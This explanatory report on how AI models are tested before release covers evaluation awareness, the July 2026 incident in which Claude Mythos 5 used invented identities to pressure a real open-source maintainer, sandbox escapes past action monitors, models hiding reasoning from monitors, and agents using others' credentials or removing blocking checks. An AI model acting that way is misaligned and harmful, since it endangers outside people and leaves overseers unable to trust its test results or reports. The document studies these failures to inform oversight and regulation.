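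Aircraft makers gather evidence in stages too. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains that flight tests of a new type, perhaps 1,000 flights, can't show that it will be safe for its whole working life. They may be enough to show that a small fleet will be safe for its first six months. Experience from those months then provides the evidence for flying a larger fleet for the next six.

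Suppose an AI model has handled a million uses without a serious failure, and its developer expands use in stages, raising the total by 10 per cent each time. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the chance of a failure in each stage is about 9 per cent for an observer with no other information. Reaching a billion uses takes 73 stages, and the chance of doing so without any failure is 1 in 1,000, the same as if the developer had expanded in one step. The benefit of the stages is that the first failure comes while relatively few people are using the model, and engineers can repair the fault before going further.

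A failure can end a company's programme. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the next year. Waymo and others could still learn from the accident and continue. If an AI system's first serious failure were unrecoverable, releasing the system in stages would only delay that failure, unless smaller faults first led the developer to the cause.

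## Why an AI system may behave differently in a test

Forecasting from tests means assuming that a model will behave in use as it did in the tests. Engineers assume the same about a hull or a parachute, and when they are wrong, the cause is a physical difference between the two settings, such as the gentler heating in flight that cracked Orion's heat shield. Unlike a hull in a pressure tank, a language model can often tell from the text it is given that it is probably being tested, and may then act differently.

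Some machines have behaved differently in tests because engineers designed them to. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A language model could behave differently in a test without anyone programming it to, because it has learned from a vast amount of text, including descriptions of how people test AI.

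Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is probably being tested. Researchers also distinguish between a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated and one that thinks its conduct is being graded. The first may act more recklessly than in real use, because nobody seems to be at risk, while the second may act more carefully. The same test could therefore overestimate or underestimate the danger.

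OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists some of the clues that a model is being tested: inconsistent replies from the tools it uses, made-up data, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular response. Better models notice more of these clues, so a setting that looked real to one generation may look artificial to the next. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, put an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, and took steps to hide who was running it. According to *Updates on AISI's work*, the agent still identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its staff.

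### Three ways to measure awareness

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can search this text for mentions of a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The figure counts every run in which the idea came up, so it may include runs in which the model dismissed it.

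A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's study, describes two findings that make the lack of a mention weak evidence that the model has not noticed. Recent models are better than older ones at leaving chosen topics out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. They can also solve harder problems without writing anything down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this with mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes.

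Researchers can instead ask the model what a task was for. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines how readily models raise the question of testing and how well they can tell a test from real use. The two can differ widely. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, but identified the task as a test 45 per cent of the time when asked afterwards. The model may have had suspicions that it did not write down, or it may have considered the possibility only because it was asked.

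The third method uses interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into something people can read. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that these tools showed that Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29 per cent of transcripts without writing anything about it. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the internal signs of awareness were connected to a choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

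These scores depend on the tools and on the judge, and there is no independent record of what a model recognised to check them against. They also don't show the direction in which awareness changes behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company offers almost no estimate of how, or by how much, awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic acknowledges this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

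A model's awareness that it is being tested would do no harm if it behaved the same way regardless, which Cheema calls evaluation invariance. Anthropic asks for this in its written principles for Claude. It allows the model to point out that it may be in a test but advises it to "behave as if the consequences may be real". Researchers can check whether a model does so by changing its beliefs about whether it is in a test and then measuring what it does.

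### One added sentence

The simplest experiment is to tell the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without an opening sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the sentence and 7 per cent with it. The sentence had little or no effect on its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

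A cue that has little or no effect on one version of a model can change the next version's behaviour about fivefold. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative. It used one task and one change to the prompt, which peralice picked as the most telling from an earlier post. The added sentence also stated what the benchmark measured, so it may have worked partly as a hint to behave well.

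Fable 5.2 also did well on peralice's wider set of tempting tasks, cheating in about 10 per cent of runs compared with about 30 per cent for the next best model. But it cheated on an ordinary public programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. A developer who saw only the tempting tasks would have judged the model too favourably.

### Models that did worse when tested

A model may behave worse in a test than in use. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, the company's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. People usually fear the opposite, that a model will behave well in the test and badly in use.

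In 57 to 84 per cent of test runs, the models wrote that they were being evaluated. Their guess about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether they noticed the test. They succeeded in 61.3 per cent of runs where they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in 22.8 per cent of runs where they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. A plausible explanation is that models that made the second guess mistook the genuine warning for a planted one and ignored it.

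Hsu and Arnesen didn't assign the guesses at random, so the runs with wrong guesses may have been harder in other ways. They also describe the matching of test and real cases as approximate. But the study shows that awareness can make a model look worse than it is. Models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so developers could still use the test to rank them. They could not use it to predict the rate in real use, because the gap between test and use was more than three times as large for some models as for others. Shipbuilders can correct a towing-tank result because they know how friction changes with size, but AI developers have no such correction.

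The same study found that models also made the opposite error. In 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of cases with real customers, they wrote that they were being evaluated. A model that makes this error may treat real people as part of an exercise.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing the hacking abilities of several models by asking them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute gave the models access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters to see everything they could do. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system.

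Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The model referred to its targets as "personas". UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

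In August, the institute did not know when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). If the agent had simply mistaken a real person for a character in the exercise, telling it the truth should have stopped the attack.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested this. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary of its work. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, applied up to 16 edits at a time, and let the model continue from there. The edits added evidence or plain statements that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Another AI model, with no internet access, made up the replies from the outside world.

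After about four of the edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. Yet even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. That is a large improvement, but with so few runs the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 per cent.

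Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in something like motivated reasoning. When it argued that the maintainer was simulated, it often gave reasons that did not support the conclusion. For instance, it inferred from a file of instructions for AI assistants that the maintainer must be an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid reasons they found were for the conclusion that let the task continue. They suspect this comes from training that rewards finishing tasks, but they could not check because they had no access to Anthropic's training data.

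Mythos 5 may have discounted the edits because the replay was itself a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues doubt that this changes their main findings about the model, since it seldom wrote that its tools were giving false results. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it wrote this too often.

Mythos 5 attacked whether or not the evidence showed that its target was real. This null result is reassuring for the similarity condition, because a simulated test would have revealed the danger before anyone connected the model to the internet. Models are harder to test when their behaviour depends on whether they believe the target is real.

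### Cleaner results from newer models

The institute also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a chance to attack an outsider. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the reason it gave most often in its written reasoning when it held back.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
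|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

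GPT-5.5's rate of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 might attack if the obstacles were smaller. The low rates of the Claude models released after Mythos 5 are also hard to interpret, because those models recognised the exercise as an alignment test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether training or test awareness explains the improvement.

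A rough calculation shows how much a model's ability to recognise tests can weaken the evidence from passing them. Suppose a safe model always passes a test, and an unsafe one that doesn't recognise the test passes 40 per cent of the time. Each pass then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 2.5, and three passes multiply them by almost 16. If the unsafe model instead recognises 96 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those, it passes 97.6 per cent of the time. Each pass then multiplies the odds by only 1.02, and it takes 95 independent passes to multiply them by ten. If one clue lets the model recognise every test, the passes aren't independent and even 95 are not enough.

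In this example a failure is still informative, because only an unsafe model fails. In practice a failure can also mislead, if the model thought that nothing was real. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 per cent of runs that the replies it received were fabricated, so it might behave differently in a real exercise. But it was still breaking its instructions, and believing that a situation is simulated is a poor excuse, since Mythos 5 attacked a real person while calling that person simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that its surroundings are fake.

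Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests measuring how well a model can notice tests and hide things from overseers, and giving more weight to good alignment results from models that do these things poorly. But a model that can behave well when it notices a test might also be able to underperform deliberately, hiding the skills this approach measures. Google faces a similar issue in its assessment of dangerous knowledge, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance under one heading.

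### Realism against safety

One remedy is to make tests more like real use, following the spacecraft engineers' rule to "test like you fly". The drawback is that a realistic test gives an AI agent real accounts and websites to use and real people to write to, and a failure then harms them.

Testers can also make a test more realistic than they intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, reported on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to it. In October the company reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies.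 Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. AISI no longer gives models open internet access by default in its hacking tests.

These decisions were reasonable, but they make the tests less like real use. Customers' agents will browse the live web, while agents in tests will see an imitation or a recording of it. A recording can show an agent real pages, but there is no one to reply to a message or accept a change to a program. The worst of the July incident happened in exchanges like these. Biologists lose information in the same way when they contain a gene drive trial.

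OpenAI's replays of real conversations make tests more like real use. A judge model mistook them for real conversations, but the model under test may be better at spotting them. OpenAI accepts that even when a task came from a real user, a single inconsistency in a tool's reply can reveal that the setting is artificial. It also uses AI agents to search for ways to make a model misbehave, adjusting the task after each attempt. These audits have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Finding misbehavior in such a search is stronger evidence than finding none.

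Supervised real use avoids artificial clues. Anthropic ran a 24-hour alignment review before it let its agents use Claude Mythos Preview more widely inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored internal use, and argues that developers should rely more on staged release and live monitoring. That approach works for failures that people can detect and correct, but it does not protect against the uncorrectable kind described in the "first critical try" argument.

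### When written reasoning stops being good evidence

If testers can't trust a model's good behaviour, they can instead read its reasoning for evidence of why it behaved well. Training can make this evidence unreliable.

Suppose a developer penalises a model during training for taking shortcuts, and the penalty also applies to what the model writes in its reasoning. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, and training rewards both equally. If the model only stops writing about them, the developer sees fewer shortcuts even though the model takes as many as before.

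Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed an error that made this possible. In about 8 per cent of training episodes, the program grading Claude Mythos Preview had access to the model's reasoning.

Models may also write less of their reasoning when they know it is monitored. OpenAI found that its agents' written reasoning became much shorter after it told them about a monitor. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading reasoning monitors in some tests.

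Monitors that cannot see a model's reasoning can judge only its actions. AISI asked models to break out of a weakly protected simulated sandbox while a monitor checked only what they did. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off refused to try in 64 per cent of runs. When it did try, it got out without raising an alarm 45 per cent of the time, or in about 16 per cent of all runs. Earlier models did so in less than 15 per cent of their attempts. A newer model that AISI has not named succeeded in 32 per cent of its attempts.

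*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute's researchers had expected. Monitors still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and they remain useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. The institute has seen no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

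## Reduced testing in AI rules and company safety policies

A regulator decides whether to approve a reactor or a drug, but developers of the most capable AI models decide for themselves whether to release a model, however incomplete its tests are. They make that decision under policies they wrote and, in the European Union, under a code that many of them have signed.

### The EU rule on similar models

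The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm across a whole society. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary guide to meeting those duties. The chapter requires developers to assess four risks in particular: loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks.

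Before selling a model, a developer must evaluate it with the best available methods, estimate the risks and decide whether they are acceptable, allowing for a safety margin. The developer must also have qualified outsiders test the model, and must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

A developer can skip some of this if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one, which the Code calls a safe reference model. The older model must meet three criteria:

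1. It went on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or it has been through the full assessment and the AI Office has its report.
2. The developer knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards.
3. There is no other reasonable ground to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three more:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
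2. It scores no higher than the older model on relevant benchmarks, apart from measurement error and minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
3. It has no known difference in design, abilities, behaviour or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model might need outside testing for hacking but not for biological weapons. If the model qualifies, the developer doesn't have to get outside tests before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also stop updating the report every six months.

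The developer must still run its own tests, but it need not repeat earlier assessments that remain appropriate. It must also justify the comparison with the older model in its report. If the older model loses its status as a reference, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. This is an exemption rather than a waiver because no official decides on it beforehand.

The provision still stood in late 2026. The European Commission's official page on the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, showed no revision in August. In October the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of another part of the same text. The 21 companies that have signed the whole Code include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A company that does not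 sign must show its compliance with the Act in another way.

### Approval by similarity

Engineers also accept a new part because it resembles a proven one. Mars Observer's builders accepted its check valves because they were much like valves already flying, but the conditions on Mars Observer were different. The EU rule guards against that mistake better than NASA's contractor did, because it requires developers to compare how the harm could come about and which tools and systems each model can reach.

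The rule is weaker in its choice of reference model. A model that was on the market before the Code came out can serve as the reference without being assessed under the Code. American medical device law has a similar shortcut. A company can sell many devices without a clinical trial by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and the chain of comparisons can start with devices sold before May 1976, when federal review began. In 2013 Brent Ardaugh and colleagues traced this chain for one metal hip joint, DePuy's ASR XL, through 95 earlier devices and more than five decades. DePuy recalled the joint in 2010, when about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years.

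AI models could form a similar chain. A model that qualifies as similar and completes the rest of the assessment can become the reference for the next one, even if no outsider has tested it. If each new model scores 3 per cent higher than the last, and the developer treats each gain as minor, the tenth new model scores 34 per cent higher than the original. Shuttle engineers' standards slipped in the same way when they compared new O-ring damage with the last damage they had accepted. The Code could prevent this by requiring developers to compare each model with the last one that outsiders tested.

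Benchmarks also detect small differences poorly. Suppose two equally capable models each answer about half of 200 questions correctly. If their errors are independent, chance alone will produce a gap of up to 10 percentage points in 95 per cent of comparisons. The Code calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to cover such errors, but the developer chooses how wide it is.

There is still a good case for the exemption. Few people are qualified to test models for biological or cyber risks, and their time is better spent on a company's most capable model than on a smaller, cheaper version of it. But the exemption saves only a modest amount of time. The Code treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, so an outside test need not delay a release by much more than a month.

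The Code also makes an exception for a developer that searches early for outside evaluators and cannot find any. The developer must then count their absence as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The exemption for similar models has no such requirement.

### Who checks the developer's claim

The AI Office does not approve models in advance. A developer must give the AI Office a report by the day the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit an interim report by that day and the full version up to 15 business days later. The interim report must explain why the developer considers the risk acceptable, but it can leave out the test results.

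Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and ask for corrections. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of them concerned outside evaluations, so the AI Office can now check whether companies have used the exemption properly. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which civil society groups ask for the EU to be able to verify evaluation results independently, because the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

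Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that companies do not have to disclose choices such as when to stop testing. That is largely true of disclosure to the public, but the AI Office can learn more because developers must describe how they decided to proceed and keep a record of key decisions for it to inspect. Even so, a developer can describe its tests fully without explaining why it did not run more.

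### What the companies' own policies require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy on catastrophic risks. The policies differ in what triggers a new evaluation and who can approve a release.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 (September 2025) |
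| What calls for new evidence | The regular Risk Report, or release of a significantly more capable model | A new or changed deployment that might reach a danger threshold not covered by existing safeguards | Regular early-warning tests |
| What allows release without a full new assessment | The model is not significantly more capable than those in the last report | The existing reports on abilities and safeguards still apply | The model has not reached a critical capability level |
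| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate; a board committee can overrule them | Internal review bodies |

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, had a more mechanical rule. Staff had to make a full assessment when a model had four times the effective computing power of the last one assessed, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. Below those levels, no further testing was necessary. The company could then release a model if its abilities were far enough from the danger thresholds or if stronger safeguards were in place. The fourfold rule was easy to check, but no experiment had shown that dangerous abilities could not appear at three times the computing power.

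Anthropic had also promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company substantially rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) presents the changes as making its decisions more transparent and accountable. It also argues that the world could become less safe if one careful developer paused while others carried on. The new policy relies on Risk Reports, which set out the evidence on all the company's models every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since 8 July, includes sections on outside review of these reports and on what the company will do if competitors are less careful.

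Outside review has become somewhat more independent since then. A change made in April 2026 allows Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, to request a review and approve the reviewers.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of danger for each type of risk it tracks, including hacking. OpenAI cannot release a model that reaches the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model that reaches the Critical level, it must have safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. In a separate document published in May, OpenAI (2026) explains how its practices fit California's AI transparency law and the EU Code.

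Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, which an internal review body must find adequate before general release. The framework is one of those that the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared with the EU Code.

OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. The argument is that a company's caution achieves little when the same danger is already available elsewhere. But a competitor's recklessness doesn't show that a company's own model is safe, and each company could cite another's adjustment as a reason for its own. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that in July 2026 the AI Office told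 signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances.

It also matters whether the people who assess the risk are independent of those who sell the product. The EU Code presumes that a company has divided these duties properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or products. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided the work of the team that assessed catastrophic risks among existing teams. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders on these risks reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

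### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because of the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable tool. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares this with the EU Code, which lists access for vetted users as an example of a safety measure.

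Anthropic's managers restricted the model because they judged it dangerous, and no threshold in the company's policy seems to have required them to. The 2025 version set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, but listed cyber operations only as something to investigate. Less cautious managers might have released the model under the same policy.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Whether two months was long enough depends on how much the model helped attackers. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June review of the public evidence, found that the ability to exploit software flaws had made a real jump, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

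### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking in OpenAI's framework. An OpenAI model under test had also got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of this type while it strengthened its safeguards, and began preparing another version of the framework.

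On 28 September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Jain said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive than earlier ones and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

The decision is good evidence that a bad test result can stop a release at a company under heavy commercial pressure. Outsiders cannot tell how bad the result was or how close earlier models came to failing, because OpenAI has not published a pass mark that others could apply to these tests.

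OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The extra training may have corrected the faults, but a developer that retrains a model until it passes will sometimes end up with one whose faults the tests miss. This possibility matters here because OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. The best check would be tests that nobody had used while retraining the model.

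### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British regulators have long required them for nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms. The author breaks the main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each, so readers can see which claims rest on tests and which on assumptions.

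In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument that a developer could make for an AI system:

- Inability: the model could not cause the disaster even if it tried.
- Control: the model might try, but the safeguards around it would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause the disaster but would not try.
- Deference: other AI systems that people have good reason to trust judge it safe.

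In 2024, Arthur Goemans and colleagues, including staff of the UK AI Security Institute, published a template for an inability argument about hacking. It breaks a cyberattack into routes and steps, chooses test tasks to stand in for them, and argues that a model that fails the tasks could not carry out the attack. The testers don't run a real attack, so the template makes the tasks easier than one to leave a margin. This works only if the testers got the best out of the model and thought of every important route.

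Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched a control argument in 2025 for an AI agent that might try to steal data from the company using it. A red team, testers who play the attacker, modifies the agent to steal data while the safeguards try to catch it. Suppose the modified agent succeeds in 1 attempt in 200 and is caught in all the others, and the company shuts it down the first time it is caught. The chance that it ever succeeds is then 0.5 per cent, however many times it plans to try. That figure holds only if the real agent is no better at stealing than the red team's version and the safeguards work as well in use as they did in the test. Korbak and colleagues say the developer must defend both claims.

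A trustworthiness argument leaves the most unproved because nobody can test directly whether a model would misuse real power. In 2025, Marie Buhl and colleagues built one around debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue and a judge rewards the more convincing one. Their argument holds only if good debaters are mostly honest, the model does not become much less honest in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. The last condition excludes any use in which one error would be irrecoverable. To keep the model honest, the developer would continue training it after release.

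Writing a safety case exposes gaps but doesn't close them, and a company that wants to release a model has a motive to treat the document as a formality. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. Its writers had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

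### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also treat early use as the rest of the test. The developer gives the model to a few users, watches what happens, and lets in more people if nothing goes badly wrong. The EU Code lists this as an example of a safety measure, along with holding back a model's weights at first.

Staged release tests the real system under real conditions, which no evaluation before release can fully do. It works best for faults that ordinary users would trigger, but it works badly for misuse because the first users are the ones a company trusts. If one in 10,000 public sessions involved a serious attempt at crime, a million public sessions would include about 100 attempts, while a million sessions by vetted companies might include none.

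GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that evaluations of biological risk had mostly covered standard public releases, and had covered trusted-access programmes less consistently. Vetted biologists in these programmes may get a version with fewer safeguards, so the risk can be different, and in some respects higher.

The method fails for weights that anyone can download, because it depends on the developer being able to withdraw the model. If a hosted model causes harm every week and the developer notices after a month, it can withdraw the model after about four weeks of harm. If people are still using downloaded copies two years later, the harm lasts about 100 weeks, and the developer may never hear of it. Giving the weights to a small group first does not help much either, because they can leak, as Meta's LLaMA weights did.

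OpenAI staged its 2019 release of GPT-2 differently, publishing the weights of four versions over nine months, from smallest to largest. It reported no strong evidence of misuse during that time. But each stage tested only a smaller version of the next model, so the company had to assume that nothing important would change with size.

A developer can do better by attacking its own model before publishing it. OpenAI postponed the release of its gpt-oss weights in July 2025 for more safety tests. Its researchers retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and judged that it still did not reach the High level. This is a good reduced-scale test because it reproduces what a malicious user would do. However, it cannot account for better retraining methods invented later, when the weights will still be available.

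### Outside auditors in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the EU Code. On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, and on 3 December the White House announced dates for putting parts of it into practice. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They agreed to do the following:

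- By 31 December 2026, each will form an internal team and hire an outside auditor "to monitor model safety". It will also announce a process for making sure that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review whether it is keeping to the accord.

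*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as nonbinding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) covers the same dates.

The companies' policies mostly lack an outsider who sees the evidence before the public bears the risk, and an auditor could fill that role. How useful this is will depend on terms that the White House's announcement left open, including whether auditors can test models themselves, see them before release, and publish objections. The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have little to audit against except each company's own policy. An auditor who depends on the company for fees has a reason to go easy on it, which is why the EU Code bars outside evaluators from depending financially on the developer.

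### The arrangements against the five conditions

| | Need | Similarity | Margin | Contained residual risk | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rule on similar models | Not required | Partly met: three criteria, but an unassessed model can be the reference | Required; the developer sets it | Partly met: the AI Office can act after release | Partly met: the developer decides, on a written record |
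| Company policies | Not required | Left to judgement | Distance from thresholds, seldom quantified | Partly met for hosted models | Partly met: a named executive decides, usually without outside approval |
| Safety cases | Not required | Argued openly | Argued openly | Depends on the case | Not covered; somebody else must accept the case |
| Staged release | Not required | Strong for ordinary use, weak for misuse | Estimated as use grows | Met for faults that can be undone; not met for published weights | Left to the developer |
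| US commitments | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Partly met: an outside auditor, with powers not yet defined |

None of these arrangements requires a developer to show that the fuller test was impossible or not worth its cost. The American live-fire law does require this, and an official has to sign the finding. An AI developer can skip a month-long outside evaluation just because a competitor is about to release a model.

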